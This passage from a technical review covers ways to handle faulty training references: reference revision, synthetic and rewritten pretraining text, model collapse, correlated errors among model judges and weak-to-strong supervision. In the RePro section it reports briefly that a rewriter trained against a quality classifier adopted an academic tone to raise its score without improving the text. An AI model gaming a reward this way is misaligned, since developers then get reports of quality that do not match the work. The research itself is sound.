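The ratings confirm that revision is much better than leaving the references alone. They say less about revision against filtering. The two differ by 0.3 points in consistency, which could easily be chance with ten patients and one rater, although the automatic hallucination rates were 5.6% and 18.4%. (The small sample is understandable, since the ratings took four days.)

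Coherence was lower with revised references, though it varied so much between summaries that the difference could be chance. Another plausible explanation is that the reviser handles each sentence separately, so a revised reference can lose the usual order of complaint, diagnosis and treatment. The worst-rated example ended by noting that the patient had another chest scan, without giving the result.

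Adams (2024) acknowledges in a later doctoral thesis, *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, that this work relied heavily on automatic measures. Experts then marked errors in machine-written hospital summaries and found false claims and serious omissions that existing measures had missed, even though the summaries were largely copied text.

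### Correcting a hundred references by hand

Human revisers avoid some of these problems, and a large pretrained model may need only a few corrected examples. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) removed or replaced by hand every unsupported statement in 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on either the original or the corrected summaries, and prompted GPT-4 with five examples from one set or the other. Two sixth-year medical students then counted the errors in summaries for 20 new patients, without knowing which model had written each one.

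| Model and examples | Unsupported or wrong statements | Missing key facts | Medical jargon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | 2.60 | 3.77 | 1.05 |
| Llama 2, corrected | 1.55 | 3.73 | 1.68 |
| GPT-4, original | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| GPT-4, corrected | 0.40 | 0.97 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The figures are averages per summary. Correction reduced invented statements without making the models leave out more key facts. The counts varied too much between patients for the differences to be conclusive, but the differences were in the same direction for both models. GPT-4 did about as well with no examples as with corrected ones, which suggests that the faulty examples had harmed its output and the corrected ones only avoided that harm. The summaries also contained somewhat more jargon after correction, a drawback in text meant for patients.

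Hand correction is slow. Each annotator spent 70 hours marking the errors in these 100 summaries and in the 100 that the models wrote. At that rate, a dataset of 45,000 references would take too long to correct. Hegselmann and colleagues also found that common automatic measures did not track faithfulness well, so an evaluation that relied on them might not have detected the improvement.

### Editing translation pairs

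In translation, the case for editing references is strongest where data is scarce. In *BitextEdit*, Briakou, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to repair one side of a web-mined sentence pair. To make training examples, they replaced one sentence in a fairly reliable pair with a similar one from elsewhere, and trained the model to restore the original. They also trained it to translate from scratch, for pairs whose faulty side had nothing worth keeping.

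For English to Occitan, a minority language, a system trained on all the mined pairs scored 20.5 BLEU. Dropping the lower-scoring pairs, about a third of the data, reduced this to 18.1. Retranslating one side of those pairs gave 23.0, and editing them gave 26.0. For English to Swahili, which had more and better data, the scores were 38.1 with all pairs, 37.6 after filtering and 38.3 after editing. In tests with Greek, editing did no better than filtering once there were more than about five million good pairs. One of the researchers checked 200 English–Greek pairs by hand and rated about 38% as perfect translations before editing and 70% after.

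A translation system can improve the data it learned from. Briakou and Carpuat (2022), in *Can Synthetic Translations Improve Bitext Quality?*, trained systems on noisy sentence pairs from Wikipedia and then used them to retranslate the same pairs in both directions. In one pair, the Greek sentence has a death in Athens, but the English has it in London. The system's English translation had Athens, presumably because the system had learned the correct translation from many other sentences. Such corrections depend on the errors being scattered, since a system would reproduce a recurring error it had learned.

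The new translations were not always better, so a classifier compared each one with the original. Bilingual judges preferred the new version in 60% of a sample, and in 87.5% of the cases where the classifier favoured it by a clear margin. Briakou and Carpuat used the new translations only in those cases, about half the data, which raised Greek-to-English BLEU from 28.15 to 29.63. Replacing every English sentence with a new translation gave a score of 28.16.

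### Rewriting instruction data

Filtering instruction data can remove many examples of one kind of request. *CoachLM* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) cites AlpaGasus, whose filter discarded many of the programming examples and left the trained model weaker at programming. To avoid such losses, the CoachLM team at Huawei asked 17 language experts to examine 6,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 requests and answers written by GPT-3.5. The experts found faults in 46.8% of the 6,000 and rewrote about 2,300.

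Experts spent 129 person-days checking and correcting part of the Alpaca dataset, and checking all of it would have taken over 1,100. Liu and colleagues instead trained a model on the experts' corrections and used it to revise the whole dataset. The share of high-quality examples rose from 17.7% to 78.9%. They report that a model trained on the revised data followed instructions 29.9% better on average, whereas putting only the experts' corrections into the data raised win rates by 8.4%. At Huawei, the revision model made cleaning 40,000 real examples up to 20% more efficient, but people were still needed.

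Later projects use a general language model to revise references. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), one model both revises answers and judges the revisions. GPT-4 compared models trained on the refined data with the same models trained on the original data. It preferred the answers of the refined-data model in 70% of comparisons for Llama 3.1-8B and 75% for a 70-billion-parameter model. GPT-4's preference is a doubtful measure of quality here, because a language model may favor the way language models write.

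Correction looks less effective on benchmarks with fixed answers. In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, Yang, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade 300,932 examples and tried to salvage 123,786 that scored low. Their method groups similar examples and merges two or more of them into a new question and answer. GPT-4o-mini then checks that the key terms are still there, that the question is complete and that the answer is direct. It rewrites whatever fails, up to twice in each round of checks. The table gives averages over five benchmarks.

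| Training data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All low-scoring examples, unchanged | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Random sample of them, unchanged | 48.3 | 54.7 |
| Rewritten one at a time | 46.1 | 52.7 |
| Grouped and merged without checks | 45.6 | 51.9 |
| Merged with checks and repairs | 52.2 | 57.4 |
| All high-scoring examples, unchanged | 50.3 | 56.0 |
| Full dataset | 48.7 | 56.8 |

Rewriting weak examples one at a time did about two points worse than using a random sample of unrevised examples, but the gap is uncertain because each result comes from a single run. Merging helped only when combined with the checks and repairs. With them, it beat the full dataset using less than a fifth as many examples, though by only 0.6 points for Llama.

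The gain may not have come from better answers. Yang and colleagues compared 30 of the 54,888 new examples with their sources by hand. The questions were usually clear, but only 18 of the answers were faithful and consistent, and only 14 examples passed every criterion. Even allowing for the small sample, at least a quarter of the new answers were probably faulty. Only 9 of the 17 examples that combined several sources from one group integrated them properly, compared with 11 of the 13 that joined two sources from different groups. The researchers point out that merging also changes the mix of subjects and tasks, so the better scores may not be due to quality alone.

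### Revising the model's own drafts

Some systems no longer start from an existing reference. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, September 2026) describes a translation model from Cohere that uses human translations only in the first of its five training stages. For a later stage, the model translates a document, a judge model marks the errors, and another model corrects them. The cycle repeats until no major error remains or it has run ten times. Training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the corrected version more probable relative to the draft.

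The corrections therefore address mistakes that this model makes. Pairing a draft with its correction also shows the model what to stop writing, which a corrected reference alone does not. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) applies the same idea to hospital summaries. A detector flags unsupported passages in a model's summary, the model rewrites them, and the model is then trained to prefer the faithful version.

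In Cohere's tests, the DPO stage raised translation quality from 76.2% to 80.1% on GEMBA, which uses a language model to grade translations. But the team also used GEMBA to select training data. The finished system scored 83.6 on GEMBA, while Cohere's general-purpose model, built on the same base model, scored 76.5. On xCOMET, a different automatic measure, the general-purpose model scored slightly higher, at 81.0 to the finished system's 80.6. This is a reason to want human ratings, though it doesn't prove that the improvement is illusory, because the two measures used different test sets.

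The model can also pick up the judge's weaknesses. The next stage, reinforcement learning with a language model as the judge, made translation worse in a few languages with little data. Kocmi and colleagues attribute this to the judge's poor command of those languages, and needed another round of DPO to repair the damage.

### What revisers add and remove

A reviser can introduce errors that are harder to detect than the ones it removes. A misaligned translation or an invented medicine often stands out because it has no counterpart in the source. The false BiPAP sentence uses only terms from the notes, so an entity filter would not catch it. Asking the reviser for more original wording increases the risk of such errors. In one example from Adams and colleagues, an unsupported finding about the brain remained in the candidates that copied least from the source and disappeared only when the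 reviser copied more.

Revisers also change text that was already good. When Briakou and colleagues ran their editor on Tatoeba, a collection of human translations, it altered about 30% of the pairs. Most changes were small spelling differences, and 97.5% of the words stayed the same. Such edits are mostly harmless, but an editor that makes larger changes could damage a clean dataset.

Revision removes some detail on purpose. The closest revisions of the hospital references averaged 300 tokens and 29 medical entities, compared with 370 tokens and 50 entities in the originals. About 20 of the original 50 entities had no support in the notes, so the reduction is roughly what the method should produce. But many of the deleted facts, like the cough medicine, were probably true, and a doctor reading the summary would want them. If another record contains the missing information, such as a list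 of medication orders, adding that record to the source would let the reference keep the detail and still be faithful.

Revised text is also more uniform. Briakou and Carpuat measured how many different translations each word received across the dataset, and found that this variety fell by 15% on the English side and 27% on the Greek side. Some of that variety had come from wrong translations, so part of the loss is an improvement. The ratio of male to female pronouns in the English text also rose from 4.1 to 4.5, probably because translation systems tend to produce "he" when the source leaves the gender open. Human translators might vary this choice from sentence to sentence, but a single revision system repeats the same patterns throughout the data, and a model trained on that data can learn them as a rule.

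## Adding clean, rewritten or synthetic text

Developers can add better text instead of removing or correcting faulty references. This can make the faulty references a smaller share of the data, replace what a filter removed, and teach a model to tell good text from bad. Language models now usually generate the new text. Mixing it with good original text has improved models in most tests. Training on the new text alone has worked worse than training on the originals in some tests and better in others, but not as well as training on a mix. Keeping the originals also seems to prevent most of the damage that researchers fear from training models on other models' output.

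Adding clean pairs without removing the noisy ones reduces recurring errors only slowly. Suppose again that 1% of translation references are copies of the source. Doubling the dataset with clean pairs cuts that share to 0.5%, so a copy becomes the most probable output only when a sentence has more than 199 equally likely translations, instead of 99. But one more two-way choice of wording doubles the number of translations, which cancels the gain. The clean pairs must also resemble the noisy ones. If they are recognisably different, the model can learn to translate text like the clean pairs well and still copy text like the noisy ones.

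### Rewriting the pages that filters discard

Strict filters can remove up to 99% of a web crawl. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling the Web*, describe REWIRE, a method that turns some of the discarded pages into training text:

1. Collect pages from Common Crawl that have passed simple rules against faults such as repetition, but not a quality classifier.
2. Have Llama-3.3-70B treat each page as a rough draft. The prompt tells it to work out the purpose of the page, plan how an expert would achieve it, and write an improved version that is no shorter.
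3. Score the new versions with a quality classifier and keep the top 10%.
4. Mix them with the top 10% of the original pages.

The table gives average scores on 22 tasks for models of three sizes, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best original pages | 28.9 | 36.2 | 42.0 |
| Best rewritten pages | 27.0 | 31.7 | not tested |
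| Both, in equal parts | 29.9 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Both, 60% original | not tested | 37.5 | not tested |
| Best original pages from a crawl twice the size | 29.4 | 36.9 | 42.5 |

The best mixes of original and rewritten text gained 1.0, 1.3 and 2.5 points over the original pages. The proportions mattered at 3 billion parameters, where an equal mix gained only 0.2 points. Rewritten text alone did worse than good original text at both model sizes tested, by 1.9 and 4.5 points.

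Less repetition may explain some of the gain, but the new text must also have added something that the next-best original pages lacked. All the runs at a given size had the same length, so a model trained only on the best original pages saw each one about four times, while a model trained on the equal mix saw each text about twice. Keeping the top 20% of the original pages also halves the repetition, but it gave 28.2 at 1 billion parameters and 36.3 at 3 billion, about the same as or worse than keeping the top 10%.

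About 82% of the added documents came from pages that the filter would have discarded. Llama sometimes wrote something new instead of repairing these pages. One spam page mixed nonsense sentences with phrases such as "insert excel into onenote". Llama turned it into a tutorial on three ways to put a spreadsheet into OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. The page explained none of them, so a model trained on the tutorial learns information that Llama supplied.

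The rewriter's own knowledge may therefore explain part of the improvement. At 7 billion parameters, the mix raised accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, from 32.6% to 44.7%, while the larger crawl raised it only to 35.6%. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can add false statements. They found no sign of harm on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 23.4% to 26.6%. This doesn't show the rewritten pages are accurate, because nobody checked their facts directly.

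### Training the rewriter to be faithful

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *RePro*, use a much smaller rewriter and train it to stay close to the page. The rewriter, a model of 1 or 4 billion parameters, learns by reinforcement learning with the reward

reward = 3 × (quality after − quality before) + meaning + structure + length

Another model rates quality out of 5. Each of the last three terms is 1 if the rewrite passes a check and 0 if it fails. The rewrite must have a BERTScore of at least 0.65 against the original, keep the same kind of layout, and be no more than 1.25 times as long. A rewrite that invented content to raise a page from 3 to 5 could earn 6 points even if it failed every check. A faithful rewrite that raised the page from 3 to 4 would also earn 6.

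The checks had a large effect in tests with 400-million-parameter models. Models trained on good original pages alone scored 19.0 on nearly the same set of tasks. Adding text from the 4-billion-parameter rewriter raised the score to 21.7, but only to 19.5 when the rewriter was trained without the three checks. In an automatic comparison of 30,000 pages, RePro's rewrites supported 95% of the originals' key points.

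RePro's text also did better than good original text when used alone, scoring 20.2, while REWIRE's scored 18.7. Rewritten text can therefore be better than original text, though this was a very small model and mixing the two was still better. Rewriting 72 billion tokens with RePro took 727 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, including the rewriter's training, compared with an estimated 63,360 hours for REWIRE.

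RePro's advantage over REWIRE is less certain in larger models. At 2.8 billion parameters, RePro's best mix gained 1.3 points over original text and REWIRE's gained 0.2, but both mixes were half original and half rewritten. Nguyen and colleagues also measured a gain of only 0.2 with a half-and-half mix, but a 60/40 mix raised it to 1.3. RePro might also improve with other proportions.

The rewriter can also learn to raise its quality score without improving the text. When Yu and Xiong used a common quality classifier as the reward, the rewriter adopted an academic tone, which the classifier scored highly. Filters have the same weakness, because text can pass them for its encyclopedic style rather than its quality.

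### What to rewrite, and how much to add

Rewriting can make poor pages useful for training, but rewriting good pages may help more. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used small models to turn web pages into tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or mathematics problems. A model trained only on pages with high educational scores averaged 11.8 on 12 benchmarks. Replacing half of that text with tutorials made from low-scoring pages raised the average to 13.0, while tutorials made from high-scoring pages raised it to 14.3. A better-filtered web dataset with no rewriting scored 13.8, so rewriting poor pages helped less than choosing better original text.

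Models trained only on the mathematics problems scored 15.2, higher than those trained on the high-scoring pages the problems came from or on the better-filtered dataset. The other three formats alone scored between 12.3 and 13.7, which beat the high-scoring pages but not the better-filtered dataset. Mixing in the original pages raised the score for all four formats, though by only 0.1 for mathematics problems. The original pages mainly restored everyday language understanding, which models learned poorly from the structured formats.

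Variety in the new text appeared to matter more than neatness. When Qwen3 wrote mathematics problems, 7,619 of 10,000 outputs began with "Problem:". SmolLM2, another small model, gave complete solutions in only 68% of a sample, but its openings varied widely. Models trained on SmolLM2's text scored an average of 16.6 across the four formats, against 14.5 for those trained on Qwen3's. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, though SmolLM2 had also been trained specifically to rewrite text.

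Studies disagree about the best share of rewritten text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models and found that about 30% usually worked best. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text alone. Niklaus and colleagues got their best results with 60% to 80%. The results may differ because Kang and colleagues measured log loss on varied English text, while Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, many of which contain questions much like those in the rewritten pages.

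Developers already use synthetic text on a very large scale. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes generating over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for a model's pretraining, about 6.5 trillion of them rewritten web text. The team started from high-quality pages, not discarded ones.

### Machine-written translations

New translation pairs can replace a crawled dataset entirely. In *CAT-Translate*, Jinnai (2026) examined five web-crawled collections of Japanese–English pairs and judged that most pairs in three of them had serious errors. After filtering, the data was still poor or too small. One filter worked well on formal text but rejected good translations of slang, so the remaining data would have covered too narrow a range of styles.

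Jinnai instead collected ordinary Japanese and English text and had two of OpenAI's open-weight models translate it. Simple rules then removed refusals, translations of implausible length, and formatting that the source did not have. Small models trained on the resulting pairs beat larger multilingual ones on business, legal and medical texts, among others, but not on a standard general test. Other parts of the training also differed, so the new pairs may not fully explain these results.

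Machine-written references have their own recurring faults. The translating models sometimes stopped before finishing their reasoning, and a human error left some of this unfinished reasoning in the training data. The trained model occasionally starts reasoning about a sentence instead of translating it.

An older method, back-translation, keeps machine errors out of the references. As *TopXGen* (2025) explains, a system translates existing text from the target language back into the source language, so only the source side is machine-written. This should be safer than Jinnai's pairs, which put the machine's text on the reference side, because errors in the source do less damage than errors in the reference. But back-translation needs plenty of good text in the target language, which small languages often lack. *TopXGen* addresses this by having a language model write varied text in the small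 language.

In *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs*, de Gibert, Attieh and colleagues (2025) machine-translated English parliamentary proceedings into seven languages and found that even noisy output could substantially improve translation for low-resource languages. The survey *Bridging the Linguistic Divide* (2025) describes the advantage of language models over other ways of making synthetic translation pairs as contested and dependent on language and subject.

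### Bad examples as a contrast

Added text can also be bad on purpose. In contrastive training, each source comes with a good text and one or more bad ones, called negatives, which the model learns to avoid. A common form of the loss is

loss = −log [e^s(good) / (e^s(good) + Σ e^s(bad))]

Here s is the model's score for a text, such as its average log probability per token, and the sum covers all the negatives. Suppose the good summary scores −1.0 and a copy with one wrong name scores −1.2. The loss is 0.60. If training lowers the false summary's score to −3.0, the loss falls to 0.13. The ordinary log loss on the good summary would be 1.0 per token in both cases, so it does not directly train the model to separate the two.

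Developers can easily make negative examples by swapping names or changing numbers in accurate references, and they know exactly what is wrong with each one. But if an error is so obvious that the model already scores the example at −6.0, the loss is below 0.01 and training barely changes the model. Useful negatives resemble the mistakes the model makes, which is why the reviser for hospital summaries was trained on plausible fabrications.

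The same condition limits what contrastive training can correct. Negative examples with swapped names may teach a model to avoid wrong names but not made-up dates. A developer who doesn't know about a recurring error won't include it among the negatives, and if the error also appears in the texts used as good examples, contrastive training reinforces it.

### A short first stage of synthetic training

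Even meaningless synthetic text may help a language model cope with noise. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (May 2026), Guo, Peng and colleagues briefly trained a model on such text before ordinary pretraining on web text. They generated it with 1,000 small recurrent networks whose random weights were never trained. The token sequences look like noise, but each token depends on the ones before it.

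The team replaced a share of the web passages with random tokens and measured the log loss on clean text. The table gives results for models with 160 million parameters.

| Random passages | Loss without first stage | Loss with first stage | Gain | Gain after twice as much pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.627 | 3.603 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| 10% | 3.659 | 3.628 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| 30% | 3.719 | 3.681 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
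| 50% | 3.818 | 3.761 | 0.057 | 0.031 |

The gain was larger at 1 billion parameters, between 0.10 and 0.15. With 15% noise, a first stage of 65 million tokens let the model reach the ordinary model's final loss with 49% less web text. An equally long first stage of clean web text helped only marginally at this size.

The order of the tokens seems to matter. When Guo and colleagues replaced the sequences with ones that kept the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples but lacked longer-range structure, almost all the benefit disappeared. Models that had gone through the first stage did not ignore noise straight away. At the start of pretraining, they used random tokens to predict other random tokens more than ordinary models did, but within 2,000 steps they did so less, while the ordinary models did so more and more.

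The benefit may fade in a full training run, since doubling the small models' pretraining nearly halved the gain at 50% noise. The billion-parameter models were trained on only about 1.6 billion tokens of web text, compared with 28.8 billion for REWIRE's models of similar size. The gain was also small on PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks, where accuracy rose from 61.6% to 63.2% at 15% noise. The method helped with naturally noisy web pages, including advertisements and repeated templates, but the team did not test it on false statements in otherwise good prose.

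### Does training on model output damage later models?

Critics object that models trained on other models' output will become narrower and less accurate with each generation, an effect called model collapse. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the cause with an example in which someone rolls a fair die ten times, then reweights it to match the results. There is a 73% chance that at least one face doesn't come up in the ten rolls, and the reweighted die can never land on a missing face. That face can return only if someone rolls the original die again. Rare facts and phrases can disappear from training data in the same way.

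The usual reply is that collapse depends on whether developers keep the original data, and the die example shows why. Two rolls of a fair die differ 83% of the time. If each new die copies only the last ten rolls, the average falls to 10% after 20 generations. If it instead copies all the rolls so far, including the ten from the original die, the average is still 71% after 20 generations and never falls below 70%. Each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so random losses of variety have less and less effect.

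Experiments with real models give similar results. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites Shumailov and colleagues, who found that rare content disappears when models train indiscriminately on model output. It also cites Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who found that models can avoid collapse if synthetic data is added to real data instead of replacing it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable with synthetic data alone but that a high enough share of real data keeps models stable.

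Dohmatob and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing on theoretical grounds that even a tiny share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives that share as 0.1%, while Kang and colleagues cite 1%. Kang and colleagues' large experiments do not support such a low limit for rewritten web pages, which did no visible harm. But textbook-style text, which a model had written from only an outline or keywords, gave a notably higher loss when used alone, and a mix containing two-thirds textbook-style text did worse than web text. Rewritten pages may be safer because each one starts from a different human text. However, all these models were only one generation away from human data, so the experiments can't rule out damage that builds up over many generations.

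Keeping the original data may also protect average performance better than it protects some individual skills. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (July 2026) reported that accumulated synthetic data could make a model better at what it already did well and worse at what it did badly. An average score can hide these losses, as well as the unwanted traits that model-written text sometimes passes on.

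Original data is also becoming harder to identify. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share ranged from 11.6% on the most widely linked sites to 27.5% on the least linked, so favouring well-linked sites would reduce AI text but not remove it. Crawls from before 2022 contain very little AI text, but they contain no information about anything that has happened since.

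## Why errors that follow a pattern escape the remedies

Suppose five annotators answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an article supports a summary, and each is wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time. With 25 annotators, that falls below 2%. But if they all make the same errors, perhaps because they misread the same instruction, the majority is wrong 30% of the time however many annotators there are.

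Agreement among annotators suggests that an answer is right if their errors are independent, but not if they all make the same errors. Five independent annotators all give the same answer to only 17% of the questions, and that answer is wrong about one time in 70. Annotators who share their errors always agree, but are still wrong 30% of the time. Disagreement therefore exposes random errors but not systematic ones.

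### How many votes a panel is worth

Real judges fall between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority choice of 100 people served as the correct answer. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics:

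effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.2. Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of nine model judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%, and better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 90.9% of the time.

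People disagree on many of the items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only two votes in a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

### Where each remedy fails

A filter can't remove an error that its judge also makes. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 references are faulty, half with scattered errors and half with one recurring error that the judge marks as correct. If the filter removes 90 of the references with scattered errors and nothing else, the share of faulty references falls from 20% to 12%, but the share with the recurring error rises from 10% to 11%.

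Errors that follow a pattern can escape filtering whenever language models both write and check the data. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) used Qwen3.8-27B to write customer messages to fit an intended answer, such as the department that should handle a complaint. A second pass then answered each question without seeing the intended answer, and the team kept a message only if the two answers matched. Khan and Misri note that this check can't remove an error that both passes share.

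They also measured how much harm such errors might do. They trained a model to choose among named options after replacing some of the training labels, either at random or with the wrong option that trained models most often confused with the right one. With the original labels, the model's accuracy was 86.9%.

| Labels replaced | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 0.2 points (could be chance) |
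| 20%, at random | 3.4 points |
| 40%, at random | 8.7 points |
| 20%, with the most confusable option | 7.4 points |

Patterned errors in 20% of the labels did nearly as much damage as random errors in 40%. Each result comes from a single run, and the team identified the easily confused options partly from the test questions, which may exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of error.

Combining several filters helps only if they make different mistakes. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026) used several noise detectors on sentences labelled as simple or difficult, then examined sentences that three of them had flagged. One detector relied on the loss, another on how labels get confused, and the third on clusters of similar sentences. The paper found no reason to suspect noise in 38.7% of the flagged English sentences and 33.1% of the French ones. Because the detectors shared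 these false alarms, removing only the sentences that all three flagged would still have discarded many good examples.

Skipping examples whose loss exceeds a threshold works only until the model has learned the errors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) found that how soon this happens depends on the type of error. When the wrong labels all fell on the longest questions, their models quickly learned to reproduce them. When the errors came from a weaker model, accuracy often improved for a while before the trained model began to copy the errors. When the errors were random, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. A developer who doesn't know which errors the data contains therefore can't tell when to start skipping high-loss examples.

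A reviser learns what correct text looks like from examples that have been accepted as correct. The reviser for hospital summaries, for instance, learned from sentences that had passed an automatic test of whether the source supported them, so it could also learn any error that the test missed.

Even a few faulty examples in a prompt can affect a capable model. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) tested how faithfully OpenAI's Instruct Davinci summarised BBC articles from XSum. Its summaries received an average faithfulness rating of 0.97 out of 1 with no examples in the prompt, but only 0.77 with five XSum references as examples. Someone who asks a model to correct references, and shows it existing ones as a guide, could reintroduce the same fault.

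Synthetic data has the same weakness, because a model that consistently makes an error in some situation will repeat it whenever that situation recurs in the data it generates. Whether a model trained on that data learns the error depends largely on how easily it can predict where the error will occur.

### Errors that a student can imitate

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned strong language models, the students, on labels from weaker ones, the supervisors. They measured how much of the gap between the two each student closed:

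gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when its labels came from a model at the level of GPT-2. A student trained on a flawed model's output can therefore avoid some of that model's errors.

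An appendix to the paper examines which errors do get passed on. The team used a language model to turn science questions into lists of numerical features, and trained a simple classifier, the student, on all of these features. The supervisors were classifiers that could use only some of the features, so the student could reproduce their answers exactly. For comparison, the team randomly flipped enough of the correct labels to match the supervisors' accuracy. They made a third set of labels by adding random flips to those of one restricted classifier.

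| Errors in the training labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| Those of a restricted classifier | Hardly better than the classifier |
| Random flips, same accuracy | Much more accurate than its labels |
| Those of a restricted classifier, plus random flips | About as accurate as the classifier was before the flips |

The mixed case separates the two effects most clearly. The student recovered from the random flips but kept the classifier's own errors.

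The team then returned to fine-tuning whole language models, and kept the error rate fixed but changed which questions had wrong labels. These were random questions, the longest or shortest ones, or those where a strong model was least confident or was correct with the most confidence. The student models' results varied greatly, so the accuracy of a set of labels is a poor guide to what a model will learn from it.

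In an extreme test, the researchers made it trivial for students to imitate the supervisor by adding its answer to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The students recovered an average of 0.002 of the gap, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. A modified loss that encourages a student to trust its own confident predictions raised recovery to about 0.8 on the original tasks, but only to 0.046 in this test.

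In the main experiments, the strongest students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did. This seems to conflict with the "capability curse", the finding that larger models more readily learned to give contradictory answers. A likely explanation is that a capable model easily recognises a simple rule such as contradicting the request, while a small model's mistakes follow no rule that is of much use to a larger model. Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easier to imitate than a weak model's, because large models have learned so much about how people write and think.

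### Why the most accurate supervisor may not be the best

In November 2026, Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, gave this dependence on the student a mathematical form. Their simplest case is a student that can learn only certain functions of its input and fits them as closely as possible. They divide a supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, e_in, and a part that it can't, e_out. The student learns the first in full and filters out the second. Measured as mean squared error,

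supervisor's error = |e_in|² + |e_out|²

student's error = A + |e_in|²

where A is the error the student would have after training on perfect labels. Suppose that A is 0.5. A supervisor with |e_in|² = 1 and |e_out|² = 9 has an error of 10 and produces a student with an error of 1.5. A more accurate supervisor, with |e_in|² = 4 and |e_out|² = 0, has an error of only 4 but produces a student with an error of 4.5.

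Comparing supervisors doesn't show which case applies. If three supervisors answer 7, 8 and 9, the differences between them are the same whether the true value is 8 or 12. Li and Cai construct an example in which two sets of true values fit exactly the same observations, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which set is right. The student learns best if the first of two supervisors gets 5/8 of the weight under one set and 3/8 under the other.

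A few clean labels can. The number needed depends on how many supervisors there are to choose among, not on the size of the student. With m supervisors and n clean labels, Li and Cai's method of choosing weights adds an expected error of at most

v × (m − 1) / n

where v is an upper limit on the average squared label. With five supervisors and 200 clean labels, that is 2% of v.

This compares the chosen weights with the best possible ones, but even the best weights may leave a large error. If every supervisor's label is 4 too low, any weighted average of them is also 4 too low, because the weights add up to 1. Clean labels would reveal the shared error, but removing it requires correcting the labels or training on the clean ones.

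The theory covers students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a language model. All the experiments are synthetic. In one, the supervisors' accuracy correlated at 0.70 with their value to the student when their errors had no particular structure, and at 0.34 when the errors were structured. Li and Cai leave open how often this happens in practice, though the appendix by Burns and colleagues suggests that the effect isn't limited to linear students.

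### When the test contains the same fault

Test results won't reveal an error that the remedies missed if the test references contain the same error. Suppose a fixed rule makes 20% of the labels wrong in both the training and the test data. A model that has learned the rule can score 100%, while a model that is always right scores 80%. If the wrong labels were random instead, the model that is always right would still score 80%, but no other model could be expected to score higher.

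Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, showed this in a simulation with known true labels. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 examples with simulated annotation errors, then tested it on 1,000 more against both the faulty labels and the true ones. With random errors, the network was more accurate than its score against the faulty labels indicated, because some of its correct answers did not match those labels. When the simulated annotators overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its score against the faulty labels could overstate its accuracy.

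High agreement between annotators did not rule this out. Researchers often measure agreement with κ (kappa), which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and accept data with a κ of 0.8. When the input only weakly predicted the correct label, the test could overstate accuracy even if κ was above 0.8.

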